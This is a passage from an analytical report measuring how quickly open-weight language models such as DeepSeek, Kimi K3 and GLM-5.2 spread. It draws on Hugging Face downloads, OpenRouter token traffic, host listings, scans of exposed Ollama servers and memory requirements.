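| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 |
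| GLM-5-FP8 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 |

The large models listed had 119 million downloads together, while a single Qwen model with two billion parameters had 207 million. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of tracked downloads of large models. Qwen leads among small models but has only one large model on the list, near the bottom. A ranking of developers by total downloads would therefore be a poor guide to whose large models people use.

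Some of these download counts may not reflect how much people use the models. The base version of Llama-3.1-405B has five times as many downloads as the "Instruct" version, which Meta trained to follow instructions, although most people who want to use a model would choose the Instruct version. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the Instruct version is the most downloaded model in its size class, and the base version isn't in the top ten. Automated requests may explain why the 405B model differs, but the public data isn't enough to confirm this.

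The download count for DeepSeek-V3.2 is just as puzzling. It had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, or about 7,000 a day. By 23 May, when it was less than 180 days old, it had 16 million, so it must have averaged at least 170,000 a day in between. Perhaps companies adopted it late, or a few large systems began downloading it repeatedly.

### Comparing a model with others of its size

The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), Lambert's way of adjusting downloads for a model's size, originally used the median of the top ten as its yardstick. The ATOM Report uses the tenth-placed model instead:

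RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the number of times people or programs have downloaded model *m* in the *t* days since its release. *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among the leading models in size class *b*. Comparing models at the same age keeps a two-year-old model from ranking above a new one just because it has had longer to collect downloads.

Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier model than GLM-5.2, had 4.4 million downloads after 30 days and 8.1 million after 90 days, but its score fell from 20.21 to 7.43. The score fell because the cutoff for its size class, calculated by dividing downloads by score, rose from about 218,000 to about 1.09 million.

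MiniMax M2.1, from another Chinese developer, has 229 billion parameters and is in the next size class down. After a week it had 93,000 downloads, 4.16 times the cutoff of about 22,000. After 90 days it had 372,000, but the cutoff had risen to about 477,000, so its score was 0.78. Lambert and Brand describe it as fading, and it did fade relative to its rivals, but people and programs still downloaded it about 2,000 times a day in its second and third months.

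Scores also change when the comparison group does. In January, Lambert's first version gave MiniMax M2.1 a score of 9.3 for the same 93,000 downloads. The new formula compares a model with the tenth-placed model instead of the median of the top ten. That change alone should have raised the score, because the tenth-placed model has fewer downloads than the median. The score instead fell by more than half, presumably because the updated group included models that spread faster in their first week.

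RAM is therefore most useful for spotting an unusually popular release within a month or so. A fixed number of downloads is a cruder threshold for marking the end of an uptake lag, but it stays the same.

### How long large models take to reach a million downloads

Lambert and Brand also give download counts at set times after release for six models above 250 billion parameters. We can use these to estimate how long each model took to reach a million downloads. The counts combine all of a model's official formats, so some are higher than the single-format figures in the table above.

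| Model | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Days to reach one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 258,000 | 2.2 million | 6.4 million | 7 to 14 |
| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 14 to 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million | 14 to 30 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 90,000 | 385,000 | 1.1 million | 60 to 90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 | 90 to 180 |
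| GLM-4.7 | 39,000 | 144,000 | 685,000 | more than 90 |

With a threshold of one million downloads, the uptake lag ranges from about a week to more than three months. GLM-4.7 had not reached the threshold by its last recorded date, so its lag is censored. Lambert and Brand picked these models because they were notable, so an average large model probably takes longer to reach the threshold. For the three fastest models, the uptake lag adds less than a month to a capability lag of four to six months.

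A million downloads does not mean a million users. GLM-5 gained about 3.6 million downloads between its 14th and 30th days, or about 228,000 a day. Such a large model needs too much hardware for there to have been 228,000 new installations every day, so many of the downloads must have been repeats. Some repeats may still reflect real use, since a company that adds servers to meet demand may download the weights again for each one.

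Early download counts for Kimi K3 suggest that new models were attracting attention faster by the summer. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it much harder to run than any model in the table. *AI Trends 2026-07*, a list on Hugging Face, recorded 99,214 downloads on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K2.5 took a week to reach about the same number. A later snapshot of the list shows 2.45 million downloads for K3.

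### The first month and the first year

Early download counts can also give a false idea of later downloads. Hugging Face reports that engagement with open models tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But Kimi K2.5 gained nine million downloads between 30 and 90 days after its release, so the average is a poor guide to the most popular models.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks of several model families, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Qwen, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted over 31 days and over 361 days after release. A fork is a programmer's own copy of a project, usually made to change it or build on it. It copies the code and documents that accompany a model, so it is a sign of interest from programmers but doesn't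 show that anyone ran the weights. The fork counts have one advantage over Hugging Face's public counts because the study counted each account only once per project.

Chinese and American programmers adopted the models at similar rates just after release. Growth levelled off earlier among the Americans, so the Chinese total ended up much higher. A forecast based only on the first month would have missed this difference.

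The evidence for a national difference is weak, though, because the study inferred each programmer's country from the time of day. It treated forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American, which gives China 18 of the 24 hours. GitHub records times in universal time, so those hours include the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The Chinese total would therefore look larger even if programmers around the world behaved identically, and the later growth in the "Chinese" curve could have come partly from Europe. The broader finding that uptake can continue long after the first month doesn't depend on identifying programmers' countries correctly.

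### Counting the models built from other models

People who adapt a model often publish the result on Hugging Face, where they can name the model they started from. Counting these derivatives gives a second measure of uptake, one that automated tests don't inflate. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026 that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, puts the total at more than 170,000 by the end of November, which is roughly in line with that daily rate.

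The number of derivatives depends heavily on the definition used. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Many derivatives also have almost no users. About 85.6% of all public models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so Interconnects and the ATOM Report count only derivatives with more than five downloads.

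Derivative counts favour small models, just as downloads do, because adapting a large model takes much more hardware. Qwen's share of new derivatives in the ATOM data rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand contrast this with DeepSeek, whose influence comes from heavy use of a few very large models that have fewer derivatives.

Derivatives can also be more capable than the originals. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official models with 1,792 community versions on six benchmarks and found that the best community versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones in every size class, with the largest advantage among small models. The real gain is probably smaller, because the community had almost ten times as many entries and so many more chances to score high by luck or by tuning to the test. Still, the first open-weight model to reach a given level of capability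 may be a derivative that appears months after the official model it is based on.

Lambert and Brand leave repackaged copies of models out of their derivative counts, because a popular small model can have many that are nearly identical. These copies are often compressed versions in GGUF, a file format that lets people run models on ordinary computers. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how much new work people build on a model, but it leaves out the copies most likely to end up on private machines.

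Longpre and colleagues kept them in and found that, among models less than a year old, LM Studio's community had the largest share of downloads of any publisher, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. LM Studio is a program for running models on one's own computer, and its community mostly repackages other developers' models for it. After downloading such a model once, a user can run it for months without sending Hugging Face another request.

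## What request-routing data show

Request-routing records measure use more closely than download counts do, because they count the tokens each model reads and writes. On OpenRouter, the main public source, open-weight models had about a third of all tokens in late 2025 and more than half by mid-2026. New models often reached a large share within weeks. But none of this traffic is uncontrolled deployment in the strict sense, because every request runs on a host's or developer's servers.

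### What a router does and records

A programmer who wants to use models from several companies normally needs an account with each. A router such as OpenRouter offers them all through one account and interface. The programmer names a model in each request, and OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs it. Switching models may only require changing that name.

OpenRouter records more than forty fields for each request, including the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, the cost, the time taken and the app that sent the request. The company's name is useful because an open-weight model can run on its developer's own service or on somebody else's. The public rankings omit that field and give one total per model, so nobody outside OpenRouter can tell how much of DeepSeek's traffic ran on DeepSeek's own service.

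OpenRouter publishes daily token totals back to January 2025 for the 50 most used models, with all others combined in one row. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so a Claude token and a DeepSeek token don't represent exactly the same amount of text. The rankings leave out requests that users keep private, and they list free and paid versions of a model separately.

### The study of 100 trillion tokens

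Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and worked from request records without seeing the text itself. They counted a model as open if its weights were publicly available, which is this report's definition of an open-weight model.

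Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The share going to Chinese open-weight models rose from a weekly low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, but over the whole year it averaged 13.0%, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from other countries. Closed models from outside China averaged about 70%, which leaves roughly 3%, presumably for Chinese closed models.

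Traffic jumped when developers released strong open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed higher afterwards. The study takes this as a sign that people were really using the models rather than trying them out. Traffic also became less concentrated. Two DeepSeek models together processed more than half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no model processed more than a quarter.

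Roleplay, which covers interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming made up 15% to 20%. For Chinese open-weight models, roleplay was about 33% and programming and other technical work 39%. Across all models, open and closed, programming had passed 50% by the end of the period, so closed models must have handled most of it.

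Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are popular for roleplay partly because they have fewer content filters. If so, some users were already choosing models for their weaker safeguards, though mostly to write fiction.

The figures for each use are rougher than the token totals. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of requests, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and its classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or around 250 tokens of English. The average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens, and programming prompts often had more than 20,000. If a program opens every request with the same instructions, its requests could easily be misclassified. Such errors probably can't explain the gap between roleplay and programming, but they could explain a difference of a few percentage points.

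### The figures for 2026

OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in late November 2025 and 210 trillion in the week ended 22 November 2026. That was the 30th week in a row in which Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* that the total reached 252 trillion the following week. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 100 trillion of those tokens, about as many as the earlier study covered in total.

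The news reports compare Chinese and American models using only the nine or ten most used models. The table adds the tokens they leave out. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October figures from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). Neither report lists the models it counts, but the September totals are close to those for OpenRouter's own top ten that week.

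| Week ended (2026) | All tokens (trillions) | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 |
| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |
| 29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 18.3 | 67.8 |

In the last week, the leading Chinese models received nine times as many tokens as the leading American ones. The ratio across all models from the two countries could be quite different, because 27% of tokens went to models outside the top ten. The week before, 38% went to models outside the top nine.

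These totals also group models by country, which doesn't show whether their weights are public. The American total can include open-weight models. For example, OpenRouter's top ten for the week to 15 September included a free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family. Chinese developers can also keep their models closed.

Open-weight models processed at least 38% of all tokens on the platform in the week ended 22 November. That share comes from two models whose weights DeepSeek has published. V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 65 trillion tokens, and the older V4.1-Flash processed 15.4 trillion. If the other four Chinese models in the top nine are also open-weight, the share rises to 53%, and any open-weight models lower on the list would raise it further.

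Two informal sources give direct estimates of the open-weight share for earlier in the year. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, an anonymous compilation of OpenRouter's daily figures, found that closed models led 60–40 in March 2026 and open models led by the same margin by mid-June. It classified whole companies as open or closed, which misplaces some models because OpenAI has released both kinds. The investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, classified individual models and put the open-weight share at 69.1% in mid-2026, leaving out models that the data didn't name. The two estimates are fairly close despite the different methods of classification.

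### How quickly new models gain traffic

Measuring an uptake lag from these data requires a threshold. A share of all tokens, say 5%, is steadier than a fixed number because the platform is growing so fast. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first with 7.22 trillion tokens in the week ended 2 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Luna ranked only fifth with 7.39 trillion.

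DeepSeek's two autumn models came into wide use almost at once. DeepSeek (2026) dates the release of V4.1-Flash to 10 September. In the six days to 15 September, the model processed 8.02 trillion tokens, or about 6% of a week's traffic. A month after release it was processing 41 trillion a week, or 24%. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 33.6 trillion tokens for the week ended 25 October, probably between 17% and 20% of the total. If DeepSeek published the weights on the release dates, both models went from open release to wide use in about a week or less.

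Much of that speed came from existing customers switching versions. As V4.1-Flash-1017 grew, its predecessor fell from 41 trillion tokens a week to 15.4 trillion. Together they processed 80.4 trillion in the week ended 22 November, so DeepSeek was also gaining traffic overall. Still, a new version of a popular model has an advantage over a newcomer because it starts with existing users.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, is a better example of a newcomer. In January it had 27.2% of the tokens in the data that Lambert and Brand obtained from OpenRouter, which cover only the ten most used open-weight models each month. If open-weight models still had about a third of all traffic, MiMo's share of the whole platform was at most 9%. Monthly figures can't show exactly when a model crossed a 5% threshold, but if MiMo crossed it in January, the lag was at most about two months.

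Free access helped MiMo-V2-Flash reach wide use. In an undated OpenRouter ranking, its free version was second among all models with 416 billion tokens, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 552 billion. A company that pays for everyone's use can make a model popular very quickly, at least while the offer lasts.

Kimi K3.1 Pro spread more slowly by this measure, although it was the most capable open-weight model of the autumn. Moonshot launched it in October and published the weights on 4 November. In the week ended 29 November it ranked eighth, two places below Claude Opus 5.5, which had 6.55 trillion tokens. Its share was therefore below 2.6%, and 25 days after publication it had not passed the 5% threshold. Its early traffic also complicates the definition of uptake lag, because people were using the model through OpenRouter before Moonshot published the weights. If a model passes a usage threshold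 during such an interval, its lag is negative.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, failed to spread on the platform. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's models had 37.4% of tokens among the top ten open-weight models in January 2025, but by August no Meta model was in the monthly top ten, though some use could have continued. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users of Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in that release, by the month they first tried it, and found that few in any group stayed. By comparison, about 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month.

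Llama 4 didn't catch on, even though Meta had one of the best-known names in open-weight models and many existing users, so neither guarantees that a new release will succeed. The study's explanation is that no group of users found Llama 4 to be the first model that could do a job they cared about. The availability of better models at the same price could explain this equally well.

Weekly rankings mostly show successful models, so an average lag based on models that reached the top ten would be too short for a new release whose popularity is still unknown. Tunguz also describes the lead passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi in late 2025 and early 2026, then to a mixture of newer models. This turnover is another reason to add up the traffic of all sufficiently strong models when forecasting the spread of a capability.

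### Tokens, users and spending

The rankings are based on token counts, which can rise without any new users. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average answer from 150 to 400. Token traffic would therefore have almost quadrupled even if the number of requests had stayed the same.

AI agents widen the difference. A person who sends 20 average requests a day uses about 128,000 tokens. An agent that uses 12.8 million tokens in a day working through a large program counts as much as a hundred such people. In September the app with the most tokens on OpenRouter's list was Hermes Agent, a program designed to run continuously. It had 1.61 trillion, about twice as many as Anthropic's Claude Code. A few thousand busy agents could move a model up the rankings even if most programmers had never tried it.

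Measuring use by spending gives a third result, because prices differ between models. In the 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost users an average of $1.96 per million tokens, and DeepSeek V3-0324 cost $0.39. Claude also processed about twice as many tokens, so users spent about ten times as much on it.

By November 2026, token counts and spending gave opposite rankings. In the week ended 22 November, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 had about nine times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5. But 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that Claude took 22% of spending on writing code, while the DeepSeek model took 5.2%. The article gives a full comparison only for this kind of work. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that premium models cost 10 to 30 times as much as others, a gap large enough to produce such a reversal.

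Cheap models dominate the token count for this reason. The four most used models in the last week of November all had "Flash" in their names, which usually means a faster and cheaper version of a bigger model. These models aren't necessarily small by the standards of Hugging Face, where most downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models below 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones on OpenRouter.

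Free access further distorts token counts because it adds tokens but no spending. Giveaways raised MiniMax M2.5's traffic, according to Dataconomy, and Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI's models out of one comparison because the models were free for a period in 2025. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% in the months after March 2026, as Chinese open-weight models grew to more than half of its usage.

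A low price alone does not bring wide use. Across all the models in the 2025 study, those priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than four cents per million tokens, but hardly anyone used it. These figures compare different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so we can't use them to estimate how much traffic a model would gain by cutting its price.

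The choice of measure affects how far frontier-level capabilities seem to have spread. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a small share of tokens but the second-largest share of spending on writing code, at 10.1%. People evidently paid for it when the work was hard. Tokens may be the right measure for forecasting mass-produced spam or scams, since cheap models can do that work. For skills that only the strongest open-weight models have, spending is probably a better measure, and by spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro was in wide use on the platform within three weeks of the release of its weights.

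### Whether OpenRouter's users are typical

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these records. Longpre and colleagues reject OpenRouter's data as skewed. Lambert and Brand accept that each source is imperfect, but report that all the usage data they found correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter "a representative lens" on language model use, but describe their results as "only a partial view" in their limitations section.

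OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share at 1% to 2% of all tokens in February, but did not show the calculation. Even in its record week at the end of November, OpenRouter averaged 36 trillion tokens a day, less than SemiAnalysis's figure for Fireworks, a single host.

Request-routing data cover a small sample of users, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is representative. A router is most useful to people who compare models and switch often. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and someone who chats with ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own app. Neither appears in the data, so the rankings probably understate the popularity of closed models.

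Another omission works in the opposite direction. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai's response to the 2025 study, points out that many small models run on people's own computers, where routers don't record their use. Aubakirova and colleagues concede this and add that total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. We don't know which omission is larger, so we can't tell whether to adjust the open-weight share up or down.

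Lambert and Brand's own figures allow a partial test of their claim, and the sources agree on the broad trend. Chinese models' share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in the 14 months to January 2026. Their share of new derivatives on Hugging Face reached 70% in February 2026, and they had overtaken American models in total downloads during the summer of 2025.

Downloads and OpenRouter traffic rank individual developers differently. Alibaba's Qwen had by far the most downloads, but DeepSeek processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, compared with 5.6 trillion for Qwen. Meta dropped out of the platform's top ten while remaining second in total downloads. MiMo-V2-Flash had heavy traffic but few downloads. OpenRouter's data can therefore support a forecast about open-weight models as a group, but a forecast of one model's spread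 requires more than one source.

The biggest gap in these data is enterprise use, which Aubakirova and colleagues say they leave out. 刘 cites the bank UBS's view that more companies began building their workflows on Chinese open-weight models in 2026, as they paid more attention to cost, but this is an analyst's judgement rather than a count. A bank or hospital may need months to approve a model that a programmer on OpenRouter can try in a minute. The lags of about a week or less for DeepSeek's models are therefore probably close to the shortest in the market.

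## Hosting data and privately run copies

Hosts advertise the models they offer, so anyone can count them. Private servers are harder to count because outsiders can see only those left open to the internet. Hardware limits how many unseen servers there can be, since a model runs well only on machines with enough memory to hold it, and the largest open-weight models need far more than a home computer has.

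### How soon hosts offer a new model

Kimi K3 was demanding to host, with 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes of files. Moonshot published the weights at 11 p.m. Beijing time on 27 July 2026, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026). The hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support that day. Huawei said its Ascend 950 chips could run the model, and Alibaba Cloud said it would sell access. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter.

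GLM-5.2 had spread just as fast in June. On the day Z.ai published the model's weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) named eight outside companies that offered it. If the uptake lag ends when five outside hosts offer a model, the lag was zero days for both models.

The number of hosts then grew slowly. By late November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for Kimi K3 listed 19 providers. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 11, and left out six of the eight providers that OpenRouter names in its summary. Neither list is complete, so only counts from the same source can be compared over time. The shorter list includes Amazon Bedrock and Databricks, which sell mainly to businesses, so large companies could buy Kimi K3 from suppliers they already used, though the listings don't show how many did.

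Kimi K3's licence did not prevent this growth. Like the licence for GLM-5.3, it restricts only large hosting businesses. A host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, while the threshold for GLM-5.3 is $10 billion.

Hosts replace old models with better ones, so a falling count would not mean that a capability was becoming scarce. The French developer Mistral also hosts other companies' models, and its *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) lists that model as deprecated from 29 September, with GLM-5.3 as its replacement.

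### What hosts charge

Most of the first seven hosts of Kimi K3 matched the price set by its developer, Moonshot, of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Four months later, OpenRouter listed 28 endpoints for the model, including some faster versions that providers sold at a higher price alongside their standard ones. Output still cost $15 at thirteen of them and ranged from $9.50 to $22.50 overall.

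GLM-5.2 became much cheaper at some hosts. Artificial Analysis combines a host's prices into one figure by assuming that seven of every ten tokens are input stored from an earlier request, two are new input and one is output. By this formula, Z.ai's launch price works out to $0.90 per million tokens. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 16 providers with prices from just under $0.10 to $2.52.

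Some of the difference may come from compression, since several hosts run versions with 4 or 8 bits per parameter instead of the original 16. Compression can make a model less accurate, but hosts seem to differ little in accuracy. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3 at each of its 11 providers and found accuracy between 95% and 101% of the reference version's.

At a hosted price of ten cents per million tokens, few people would save money by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Those who still do probably want privacy, a version that no host can change, or freedom from a host's rules. Low hosting prices should therefore reduce the number of private copies but have little effect on the users that a host would ban.

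OpenRouter's page shows that Kimi K3's recent traffic was spread across many hosts. The busiest of the 28 endpoints handled only 14.4% of the tokens.

### Scanning for private servers

Ollama is a free program for running models on your own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The security research group SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, to find servers that people had opened this way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations over 293 days, from 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), which covered the study in January.

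The total of 175,108 is much higher than the number of servers running at any one time. In the scan, 36% of the hosts appeared only once, and together these made up less than 1% of the observations. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. The scan recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each reachable host once a day, roughly 25,000 servers were open on a typical day, a seventh of the total.

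Some of the hosts seen only once may not be separate machines. Many internet providers change a home's IP address from time to time, and a scan that identifies machines by address would then count the same computer again.

Many of these servers were in homes, but it isn't possible to tell from the study how many. One way of classifying networks put 56% of them on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Another put 32% on telecom and residential networks and the same share with the largest cloud companies. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% fitted no category. A cloud company can shut down a server it rents out, but an internet provider can only disconnect a home computer, which can still run the model offline.

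The servers mostly held small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, followed closely by 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. Most models were compressed, and formats with 4 bits per parameter made up 72% of the formats observed.

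These figures show which models people had installed, which may differ from what they used. Hosts most often had two or three models, and 1.46% had 20 or more. Machines on home networks tended to hold more models but were less often running one when scanned. About 5,000 hosts were both capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87%.

The number of servers also doesn't show how many people used them, because many required no password and a stranger who found one could run a model on it at the owner's expense. Spammers could get uncontrolled use of a model this way without suitable hardware of their own. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" instructions, about one in 900, but it could see only the instructions that a server revealed when queried.

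### What a scan misses

A scan for open Ollama servers misses every copy of Ollama that still has its default setting and every server behind a firewall. It also misses other programs that do the same job, such as vLLM. A scan would probably never find a deployment like Hugging Face's private copy of GLM-5.2, which its staff used to investigate a break-in.

The open servers are an incomplete and biased sample. A bank that runs a large model for its employees will normally put it behind a firewall, while a hobbyist with a small model may open a port for convenience and forget to close it. Large models could therefore be more common on private servers than the scan suggests.

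Estimating the total number of servers would require knowing what share of owners leave theirs open, which the scan does not show. If one in ten did, 25,000 open servers would imply 250,000 in all. If one in a thousand did, the total would be 25 million.

### How much memory a model needs

To run at full speed, a model's weights must fit in the fast memory of a graphics card or data-centre processor. The amount they need is simple to estimate:

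memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. A model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 7 at 4 bits. The table applies the formula to four models and compares the results with the 32 gigabytes of memory on the RTX 5090, a top gaming card.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Memory at 16 bits (GB) | Memory at 4 bits (GB) | RTX 5090 cards needed at 4 bits |
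|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical model from the scan | 14 | 28 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | 31 | 62 | 15.5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | 1,506 | 377 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 1,400 | 44 |

The formula gives a minimum. For GLM-5.2 at 16 bits, it matches the published file size of 1.51 terabytes. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format, but its files are about 160 gigabytes larger than the table suggests. According to SemiAnalysis, that format stores parameters in groups of 32. Each group also needs a number that sets its scale, and at 8 bits each, these numbers add almost 90 gigabytes. Some parts of the model probably also use more than 4 bits per parameter. Any model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and more when several people use it at once.

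Large models now usually use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces computation but not memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page explains that the model contains 896 small networks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion of its parameters are active at a time. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* points out that all the experts must stay loaded, because the next token may need different ones. An owner can keep part of a model in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

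At its actual size, Kimi K3 would fill 49 RTX 5090 cards. At up to $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost about $120,000. In practice, an operator would buy or rent data-centre machines. Moonshot's page on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists one compatible Dell server, built with Nvidia's B300 processors, while LLM Gateway describes a cluster of several machines. A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford the cost, but almost no hobbyists could.

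The same arithmetic helps explain why the Ollama scan found mostly small models. At 4 bits, the weights of a model with 8 to 14 billion parameters take up only 4 to 7 gigabytes, and many ordinary gaming cards have that much memory. Bias in the sample may also have contributed, but the result would probably have been similar without it.

### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate of a year or less is based on models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090. These models matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

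One example in Epoch's data is Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which Alibaba released on 29 July 2025. On three of Epoch's four measures, the first closed model to score at least as high was OpenAI's o1, from 5 December 2024, a lag of just under eight months. On the fourth, a combined index from Artificial Analysis, it was o3-mini, from 30 January 2025, a lag of six months. The Qwen model needs 62 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it fits on the card only after compression, which may make it slightly less accurate.

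Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The 2025 estimate is still the only one for consumer hardware in Epoch's list of its work on open models, which runs to late October 2026. The largest open-weight models have grown a great deal since that estimate, and it isn't clear that small ones have kept pace.

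A more recent forecast is less optimistic about small models. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. If both are right, that level of ability will take about two years to reach a home computer. Under Epoch's range, it would get there by December 2026.

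Osman's forecast rests on how fast hardware needs have fallen. According to the transcript from AI Engineer, GLM-4.5 Air, a model from July 2025, needed at least four RTX 3090 cards, and a year later a single card could run a much more capable model. That is at least a fourfold reduction in a year. GLM-5.2 needs to shrink about twelvefold to fit on one RTX 5090, which would take 21 months at a fourfold annual rate. Osman's forecast of 18 months is therefore reasonable, but it extrapolates from one example.

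Both estimates concern general ability. A narrow skill could reach home computers sooner if a developer trained a small model for it. For general ability, a lag of one to two years seems more likely than Epoch's six months because the largest models have grown, but no one has measured the lag since 2025.

### What limits the number of private copies

For a model the size of Kimi K3, hardware gives a much tighter upper limit on the number of running copies than downloads do. Running a separate copy for each of its 2.45 million recorded downloads would take as much memory as about 120 million RTX 5090 cards have. Chip sellers and cloud companies know who has bought or rented machines large enough for such a model, so in principle they could estimate the maximum number of copies. They could not easily tell which of those customers were running Kimi K3.

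For small models, the available evidence gives only a lower limit on the number of privately run copies. About 25,000 open Ollama servers were probably reachable on a typical day in the scan, but nobody knows how many more were behind firewalls. Download records don't give a firm upper limit because, as AISI points out, people can pass copies to one another.

The upper limit for large models also stops being useful once a smaller model reaches the same capability, because anyone with a good gaming computer can then use that capability privately at a practical speed. Until then, only people with access to data-centre hardware can do this.

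## Mathematical models of adoption

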